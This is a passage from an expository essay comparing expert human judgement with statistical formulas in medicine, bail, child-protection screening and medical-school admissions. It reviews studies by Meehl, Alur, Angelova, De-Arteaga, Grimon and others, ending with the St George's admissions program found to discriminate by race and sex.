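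Meehl still thought that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare. This is the simplest kind of private information, and it isn't tacit. The reason for overruling the equation is also unusually strong, since nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that the injury will keep him at home. A counsellor who senses that a student lacks drive has a much weaker reason to depart from a formula's prediction.

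The broken leg moves the professor into a different group, people who can barely walk, and few of them go to the cinema. Statistics still apply, so the example doesn't support the common complaint that they are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer that complaint with a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. He will choose the one with a single bullet, although he is unique and will pull the trigger only once.

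### The count of studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), is a much larger review that statistically combined the results of many studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

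In an earlier count from the same project, Grove and Meehl found that the formula predicted better in 64 of 136 studies, the clinician predicted better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. They treated a difference as a tie if it was smaller than the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. In most of the studies the clinician had all of the formula's data plus more, and the formula never had more than the clinician. The eight studies in which the clinician did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' additional information.

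Most later comparisons have also favored statistical methods over human judgment. In the most stringent group of studies on mental-health practitioners, these methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. Formulas have also done better than people at combining evidence about job applicants and students.

These results seriously challenge the last step of the argument from tacit knowledge, the prediction that an algorithm will do worse wherever people's unstated knowledge matters. They also make it harder to claim that practice supplies what formulas lack, because Grove and Meehl found that a clinician's experience made little or no difference. But the clinicians may still have known something useful that the formulas left out.

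In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination, and some were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale was right about roughly 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff about 45%, based on the percentages that Grove and Meehl reproduce. Psychiatrists formed impressions like these every day, but they may have been worse at weighing 30 of them at once.

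### How a less accurate expert can know more

An expert can have useful private information and still lose to a formula, because she may use the rest of the evidence badly or inconsistently. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a small model. Let X be a recorded fact about a case, U a piece of private information, and Y the outcome, which also depends on chance, ε₁:

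Y = X + U + ε₁

The algorithm has only X, and the best it can do is to predict X. The expert can observe both X and U, but she registers only whether each is positive or negative, and her moods add some noise of their own, ε₂. Her prediction is

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

where sign(X) is 1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. As a real example of such noise, Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan's finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly.

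Suppose that X is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, and that both noise terms have a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is then 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling her predictions as favourably as possible reduces her error to 1.92. Yet her predictions contain information about U, which no algorithm that has only X can supply.

Suppose a second expert cannot observe U and predicts sign(X) + ε₂. With the same distributions, her average squared error is also 2.67. A hospital that compared the two experts' accuracy would find no difference between them, although only the first can add anything to the algorithm. The hospital would need a different kind of test to tell which expert can.

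### Doctors, bleeding patients and a nine-item score

Alur and colleagues tried such a test on emergency doctors who see patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, which is sudden bleeding in the gut. More than 500,000 people a year receive treatment for it in the United States. The first doctor to see them must decide whether to admit them to hospital or send them home. The cause is often hard to determine at that point, and the definitive examination, in which a specialist looks inside the gut with a camera, is invasive and expensive.

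Doctors can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for two blood tests (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. A ninth input, the patient's sex, affects how many points a given haemoglobin level earns. The total runs from 0 to 23, and American and international guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

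The score has no item for blood-thinning drugs, although they can make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may also omit them, for instance if he has rarely seen a doctor, but an emergency doctor can ask him whether he takes any.

The data covered 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues counted patients as having needed admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition. The researchers then compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone whose score is above a certain number.

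| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but this depends on how much worse it is to send home someone who needs care than to admit someone who does not. Admitting only patients who score above 1, in line with the guidelines, would avoid about 50 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients compared with the doctors' decisions, but would wrongly send home about four more people. Many doctors would not accept that trade-off. Admitting only patients who score above 7 would produce the largest number of correct decisions overall, but it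 would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay, so no hospital could use it.

### Swapping the decisions

The test for human expertise checks whether doctors can tell apart patients who look the same in the data, not whether they are more accurate than the algorithm.

First, the researchers pair patients whose nine inputs match. Then they toss a coin for each pair, and on heads they swap the doctors' decisions but not the outcomes, so that the patient who went home counts as admitted and vice versa. They count the mistakes in this shuffled dataset, then repeat the whole procedure many times. Finally, they calculate τ, the proportion of shuffled datasets that contain fewer mistakes than the real one, with ties decided at random.

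If the doctors have no relevant information beyond the nine inputs, it is a matter of luck which member of a pair they admit, and the shuffled decisions should do as well as the real ones. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that, among patients with the same record X, the doctor's decision Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y. A very small τ is evidence against this hypothesis.

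Here is a made-up example with five pairs of patients.

| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Real mistakes | Mistakes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | admitted, needed it | sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| B | admitted, needed it | sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| C | admitted, needed it | sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| D | admitted, did not need it | sent home, had to return | 2 | 0 |
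| E | admitted, needed it | admitted, did not need it | 1 | 1 |

A swap in pair E changes nothing, because the doctors made the same decision about both patients. A swap affects the number of mistakes only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ within the pair. Tossing a coin for each of the other four pairs gives 16 equally likely results. One of these has fewer mistakes than the doctors made, and four have the same number. Counting half of the ties gives a τ of 3/16, or about 0.19. The doctors were right about three of the four pairs, but luck could easily explain that.

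The real result is very unlikely to be due to luck. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the decisions increased the number of mistakes in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. If each of these 44 pairs were a coin toss, the chance of such a lopsided result would be far below one in a billion. The researchers also obtained the smallest value of τ possible with the 1,000 shuffled datasets they used. When they paired patients by total score instead of the nine inputs, 36 swaps increased the number of mistakes and 3 reduced it.

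The doctors therefore seem to have used information that the score lacks, although simple rules based on the score performed at least about as well as they did. The test is much better at detecting such information than at measuring its amount. A swap made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, in many cases probably because the doctors had admitted both patients.

The study's main weakness is its definition of the outcome, because a patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital only if somebody admits him. Imagine two patients with identical records and equally serious bleeding. The doctor admits one, and a specialist treats him. The other goes home, and his bleeding stops by itself. The study would count both decisions as correct, even if the doctor had chosen between the patients at random. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides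 on the procedure, and that they could see whether patients came back. This reduces the problem, but nobody can observe what a specialist would have done for a patient who went home, and the researchers could have missed patients who returned to a hospital outside the system. They acknowledge that their method does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome, and some of the 42 pairs may have arisen from such effects.

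### Patients whom no model can usefully tell apart

Pairing works well with nine simple inputs but badly with richer data, because no two chest X-rays are identical. Even among the bleeding patients, exact matching produces groups too small to reveal which kinds of patient benefit from a doctor's opinion. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced identical records with a looser idea, algorithmic indistinguishability. They start with a class F of models that someone could realistically use. A set of patients S is indistinguishable for that class if, for every model f in it,

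| Cov( f(X), Y ) | ≤ α within S.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Once we know that a patient is in S, no model in the class can do much more to predict the patient's outcome. Whether a set qualifies depends on the class, since a richer class may contain a model that can tell the patients in the set apart.

The researchers divide all the patients into such sets and check whether the expert's predictions are still related to the outcomes within each. If they are, a simple formula that uses the expert's prediction Ŷ will beat every model in the class on that set:

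error using Ŷ ≤ error of any f − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

where the errors are average squared errors. Suppose that S contains 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and that α is 0. No model in the class can do better than to give everyone a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.25. A doctor picks out 50 patients as ill and is right about 35. Giving her 50 a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.3 reduces the error to 0.21. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and four times its square is 0.04, which is exactly the improvement.

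They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the models overall. But all eight models answered "yes" for 148 of the images, so none of them could separate the patients in this group who had the condition from those who did not. The radiologists could do so to some extent. They correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in the group without the condition, while recognising 84%, 73% and 93% of those with it.

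Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this set. This is true on their chosen measure of correlation, which gives a score of zero to anyone who answers "yes" every time, but the radiologists had little or no advantage in the number of mistakes. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the models, which answered "yes" for every patient, made 42 mistakes each. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. Their answers contained information that the models' answers lacked, but replacing the models with a radiologist would have avoided one mistake at most.

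In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an "escape room" puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Algorithms made the same prediction from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A model built from small decision trees was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of human guessers. Yet people's guesses were still related to the outcome among escape-room groups that no small decision tree could usefully separate. The guessers may have noticed expressions or postures, but the experiment did not establish what they relied on.

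*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returned to the bleeding patients. The researchers used all decision trees with at most three successive questions as their class, which gave them seven sets of patients. The doctors' decisions were still informative within these sets. However, adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could have been chance.

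The doctors' knowledge might still be valuable for some patients and not for others. A hospital could admit everyone in one set, send everyone home in another, and leave the decision to doctors in a third. One policy left only one set to doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77% under the doctors. It admitted 97.4% of those who did, short of the 99% expected under guidelines. A more cautious policy automatically admitted everyone in the highest-risk set and left all other patients to the doctors. Its results were the same as the doctors' own, because they had already admitted everyone in that set.

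Grove and Meehl had dismissed the suggestion that clinicians should use both an equation and their own judgement, because the two can disagree. If an equation favours an applicant to dental school and the admissions committee does not, the school still has to accept or reject him. Sorting patients into sets partly answers this objection, because a hospital can decide in advance whether to follow the score or the doctor for each set.

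### Skill or an unrecorded fact

In these tests, U can be anything the expert uses that is missing from the data. The doctor may have asked about blood thinners, noticed that the patient was pale and frightened, or sensed that something was wrong without being able to say more. Each of these would produce the same lopsided count of swaps, but only the last is clearly tacit knowledge. Judges who see a defendant in court may also have either kind of information.

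The comparison was also fairly easy for the doctors, whose decisions only had to add something to the nine facts in the score, far fewer than a modern hospital has on file. A model trained on medication lists, previous visits and all laboratory results might recover part of what the doctors used.

The X-ray experiment comes closer to isolating skill, because the radiologists had no private information and saw only the image that the models received. A better model might learn to use whatever the radiologists saw in the image. But the experiment took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Some of the three radiologists' success may therefore reflect habits of reading X-rays that they shared with the five, and those habits may sometimes be wrong about the lung.

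Researchers could separate the possibilities by asking doctors to write down their reasons at the time, adding these notes to the data and running the test again. Alur, Raghavan and Shah's method can already handle free text. If the doctors' decisions no longer added any information, what they knew could have gone into the record all along. If the decisions still added information, tacit skill would become a more likely explanation, though a hurried doctor may also leave out things she could easily have written.

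A formula can use even knowledge that a doctor cannot explain. Grove and Meehl note that an equation can include a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn", and Wittman's scale depended on impressions of this kind. An emergency doctor who cannot say why a patient looks ill can still rate how ill he looks from one to ten. The hospital would then still need her trained judgement, even if it left the final decision to the formula.

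## Bail judges and child-protection screeners who overrule a score

Bail judges in many American courts now receive a risk score for each defendant, and workers in some child-protection offices receive one for each child reported to them. Both groups can overrule the score. A doctor who wrongly sends a bleeding patient home may learn of her mistake when he comes back, but a judge who wrongly jails a defendant before trial does not find out, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Most of the judges in one large city made worse decisions when they overruled the score, while the evidence about child-protection workers is more favourable.

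### Selective labels

A bail judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Her task is to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new offence.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 misbehave, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, 9 of whom misbehaved. The judge jailed the other ten. The algorithm's rate would have been 11% (9 in 80) if none of those ten had misbehaved, and 24% (19 in 80) if all of them had. Nobody can tell from the court's records whether the algorithm is better than the judge or much worse.

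Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. The label, here the defendant's conduct, exists only for people whom a judge released. The judge may have jailed the ten because of private information, such as a threat against a witness. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts makes the algorithm look better than it is.

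*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), an influential study, compared bail judges with a model made of many small decision trees and found that the model could do substantially better than a judge working alone. It did not settle whether a judge who sees a score and can overrule it does better than the score alone.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who overrule a score in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, has the same main findings.

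For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. An algorithm calculated the scores from facts such as age and previous convictions, and recommended release or detention. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use: a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and telephone number if he had them, and sometimes an officer's note that he seemed mentally ill or posed a threat to someone.

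Almost all of this private information was on paper. The judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, where the defendant appeared by video from the jail. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The judge's impression of his face or manner, which might be hard to put into words, therefore had little chance to influence the decision.

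The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that judges work in shifts. People arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges largely by chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. This allowed the researchers to estimate the missing outcomes.

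The researchers took all defendants who scored at or below a cutoff. If one judge had released every such defendant assigned to her, her cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. Where no judge had done so, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave estimated misconduct rates of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this at other cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate for every release rate the judges had used.

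They could then calculate, for each judge j,

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Aⱼ

where Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people she released, and Aⱼ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Using the same proportion keeps strictness separate from skill. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them by risk exactly as it does, has a Δ of zero. If Δ is positive, she would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking.

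Angelova and colleagues estimated that discretion raised misconduct for 90% of the judges. Across all the judges, it raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

They also reported that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This result is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. They calculated that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released. That difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of 1 point.

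The 90% figure has firmer support. It depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line seldom has to be extended far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, they could have shown only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

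The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. So a difference in priorities, such as a judge worrying about violence and caring little about missed hearings, doesn't seem to explain them. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

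The city's algorithm was a simple points system, so it was not especially hard to outperform. When Angelova and colleagues instead compared the judges with the kind of model Kleinberg and colleagues had used, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half. Sex, race and political party made no detectable difference, and neither did years on the bench, much as Grove and Meehl had found for clinicians. The only background that mattered was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

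The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which judges made up the 10%, so the researchers divided all the judges into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. They counted a judge as high-skill if her estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, and some of the high-skill judges probably did worse than the algorithm too.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts in the score. To isolate the effect of anything else they considered, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct by defendants than following the model's predictions would have, and the weaker judges' decisions led to more. Whatever else the judges considered seems to have helped the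 better ones and hurt the weaker ones.

Some of the weaker judges' mistakes were easy to identify. They were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. Yet they were more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning, which is a strong sign. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the weaker judges gave more importance than the better ones to race, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

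The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, although that case had almost no bearing on later defendants. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. A formula would not react to an earlier case in this way, and the judges' reactions added prejudice as well as noise to their decisions.

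It is harder to say what the better judges knew. Facts that the researchers could code from the reports accounted for almost none of these judges' advantage. They may have had a tacit skill in reading a report as a whole. But they were also more likely to make drug treatment or supervision a condition of release, whereas the weaker judges more often demanded money. If treatment or supervision keeps some people out of trouble, the better judges may have prevented misconduct without being better at predicting it. The study measures misconduct after the judge has set her conditions, so it can't fully separate skill at prediction from the effect of the conditions.

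### A hotline with a faulty score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A screener takes each call and decides whether the county should investigate. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but leaves most of the others to her judgement. She can also look through hundreds of items about the family in the county's records.

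In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. Two models estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the family. If the estimated risk of removal is in the top range, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, although the screener can decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

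The county later discovered that the tool had been displaying wrong scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like one with little or none. The fault had created an experiment that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the wrong and the corrected scores in 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

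The screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after they began using it, but afterwards they chose more of the cases that it rated as risky. Even so, they often investigated a case despite a score that was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation "mandatory", they were about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was low as if it was high.

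The screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled as mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. Below the top range, they showed little sign of noticing inflated scores.

A screener who agreed with the corrected score could still be wrong about the child, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had spotted families who needed attention. However, the county sometimes updated its records after a call, for example if the suspected abuser turned out to be someone else, so some corrected scores may include facts that nobody knew when the call came in.

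The screeners could still open the family's records, which were correct, and they had learned to read them before the tool existed, so they probably did not need any mysterious intuition to do this. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would have done it as well. If new screeners learn to rely on the score, the county could lose a skill that protected it from the score's mistakes.

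### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded from Allegheny's data that the tool alone would have treated Black and white children more differently than the screeners did. The county then pointed out problems in the data and sent them a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new results for cases in which screeners had a choice were as follows.

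| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the first analysis, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for the screeners who used it, so this finding held in the new data.

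The figures for the tool alone assume that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. That would have meant investigating more children of both races, so part of the larger gap may come from the lower threshold. The threshold probably doesn't explain all of it, because under the tool alone a Black child would have been about 36% more likely than a white child to be investigated, compared with 16% under the screeners. The gap was about the same before and after the tool arrived, so the screeners prevented the wider gap that full automation would have created but did not narrow the existing one.

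A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. If Black children in the county were in more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. But the tool's training labels are past removals and reports, so if officials and neighbours were quicker to act against Black families, the tool will predict that they will do so again.

The two analyses gave opposite results on whether the tool or the screeners were more accurate. In the first, the tool alone was right in 51.0% of cases and the screeners in 46.5%. In the second, which used better data, the tool was right in 48.4% and the screeners in 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They also doubted the measure, because it counts a decision as correct if it agrees with what the tool was built to predict. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, and the screeners did not accept that predicting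 removals was their job.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided several of these difficulties when they studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They measured success by hospital records. A child can end up in hospital with an injury whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this outcome is available for every child and does not depend on the agency's decisions.

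In this county, a team of about five people meets on weekday mornings, reads out each report, discusses it and reaches a unanimous decision. The team investigates about 30% of reports. The tool predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, again on a scale from 1 to 20, with an AUC of 0.76. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's history with the agency, and it has no information about the allegation in the present report. A child with a clear allegation of sexual abuse but no family history with the agency could therefore get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

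For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly assigned households to two groups, and the team could see the scores for only one group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children. The workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it, although they didn't have to use it.

Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The drop was largest among the most seriously harmed children. The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which cases to investigate.

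Some caution is warranted because Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the most seriously harmed children. The trial also belonged to a research programme led by people who develop such tools. But random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence than a comparison of the county before and after it adopted the tool.

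The teams did not simply follow the scores, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills inferred from notes of the teams' discussions that the score led the teams to talk more about things it did not cover, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. One explanation is that the score saved the teams from having to piece together the family's history, which left more time for the new allegation. The teams may also have considered which children a visit would help, since an investigation may be unlikely to help even a child at high risk.

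When teams had the score, they investigated fewer Black children whom the tool rated as low-risk, and harm to those children did not clearly increase. This finding is tentative because only about 170 of the children were Black.

The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not. The law did not allow a group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate indirectly, without the backing of random assignment, that workers and the score together would do better than the score alone.

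### When an override adds knowledge

Bail judges and child-protection workers could both overrule a score, and the available evidence suggests that the child-protection workers used this power better. They seem to have had more useful information to add. The Colorado tool omitted the allegation, which is the most important fact about a new report. The Allegheny tool sometimes processed records incorrectly, and the screeners could read them correctly. The bail algorithm already used criminal history and the type of charge, so the judges had fewer useful facts to add and many distracting ones.

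This is mostly private information, not tacit knowledge, and a county could feed many of these facts to a better model. Someone would still have to judge which facts matter, and that is hard: the bail judges all saw the officer's warnings and the missing telephone numbers, and most gave them the wrong weight.

Working in a team may also help. A judge who has just heard about a murder decides the next case alone, whereas a Colorado worker in the same frame of mind has to persuade four colleagues. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Feedback could help too. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants went on to misbehave, so that judges can learn which of their own impressions to trust.

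But part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured success. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and found that a few judges did better than the algorithm even though the average was bad. Nobody has done this for individual screeners. Their average is good, but assessing them one by one might show that many do worse than the tool.

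That variation makes it hard to set one rule for all judges. A court that bans overrides to prevent the overreactions also loses whatever the best judges contribute. Letting only the best judges override would be ideal, but Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify them, even with more than three years of data.

### What a number does to the decision

All these studies judge an override by its results. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that this misses part of the problem, because introducing an algorithm changes what people are deciding. An algorithm needs facts it can count, so facts that are hard to count drop out or lose influence. Officials then pay more attention to the part of the question that has been quantified.

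Solove and Matsumi's main example is the sentencing of criminals. An algorithm can estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but it can't determine how much that should affect his sentence. A judge given a precise risk score may focus on the risk and think less about what punishment he deserves. They add that a sentencing decision has no correct answer, so its accuracy can't be measured. Even the prediction is unstable, since whether he reoffends depends partly on what happens to him in prison.

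They also doubt that human oversight will correct this. They cite an experiment in which the warnings about risk scores that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires had no significant effect on people's decisions. An official may have to justify departing from a score but not following it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some support for this concern. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common, and her results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

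The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended algorithms in a 2022 article, *Governing by Algorithm?*, which Solove and Matsumi quote. He argued that algorithms can eliminate the "unwanted variability" in human judgements, which he called noise, and can counteract some human biases because they take no mental shortcuts. He accepted that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data or the outcome it predicts is tainted, but thought that well-built ones held great promise for government.

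The bail study shows the noise Sunstein had in mind. Some judges in the city released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was on shift when the police brought him in. Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency can help people. If officials are biased in different ways, a person who fares badly with one may fare better with another, whereas a biased algorithm treats everyone in his position badly every time. This is a fair point about people who apply to many employers or banks, but it is much less persuasive for a defendant who gets one bail judge. Biases that many judges share also do not cancel out.

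A consistent rule is also easier to examine and correct, but only if somebody checks it. Allegheny's tool displayed wrong scores for some time, and screeners limited the damage because they were free to disagree with it. Sunstein's argument depends on the algorithm being well built, and an office that removes human discretion loses one way of detecting a faulty one.

In Colorado, the score apparently led workers to talk more about matters it did not measure, so the claim that numbers crowd out everything else seems too strong. But managers there had trained the workers to treat the score as one consideration among several. An office that expects its staff to obey the score might get the result that Solove and Matsumi fear.

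Their argument applies less to bail than to child protection. The law already required the city's judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a score for that risk did not narrow the question much further. A child-protection worker has to consider whether the allegation amounts to abuse, whether a visit would help and what an investigation would do to the family. If a county made the score binding, it would replace those questions with a prediction about foster care.

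## Prejudice learned from past admissions decisions and from text

Nobody could say how much prejudice, if any, Allegheny's tool had learned from past removals and reports. More is known about a much simpler program at a London medical school, which its author built to copy the decisions of the school's selectors. An official inquiry later examined what the program had copied.

### The program at St George's

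In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. About 70% of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, helped read the forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to mimic their choices. He wanted to save time and hoped that a program would treat applicants more consistently than tired doctors did.

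According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen kept adjusting the program until, in 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race. The program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and classified each person as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

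Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier (2020) describes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* how he asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, which produced a score of 19. He then asked for the same applicant as a woman who was not white, and the score changed to 37. High scores were bad, so the school would have interviewed the first applicant and rejected the second. (IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, but the sizes match: 15 and 3 make 18, the difference Collier saw.)

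Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission's report of February 1988 found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex. The commission decided against serving the school with a formal notice. According to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *St George's Medical School*, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. It also offered places to three people it had rejected.

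### Agreement as the goal

The school's administrators took the program's close match with the panel as proof that it could replace the panel. Lowry and Macpherson concluded from the same figure that the program had added no new bias and only reflected the bias that already existed.

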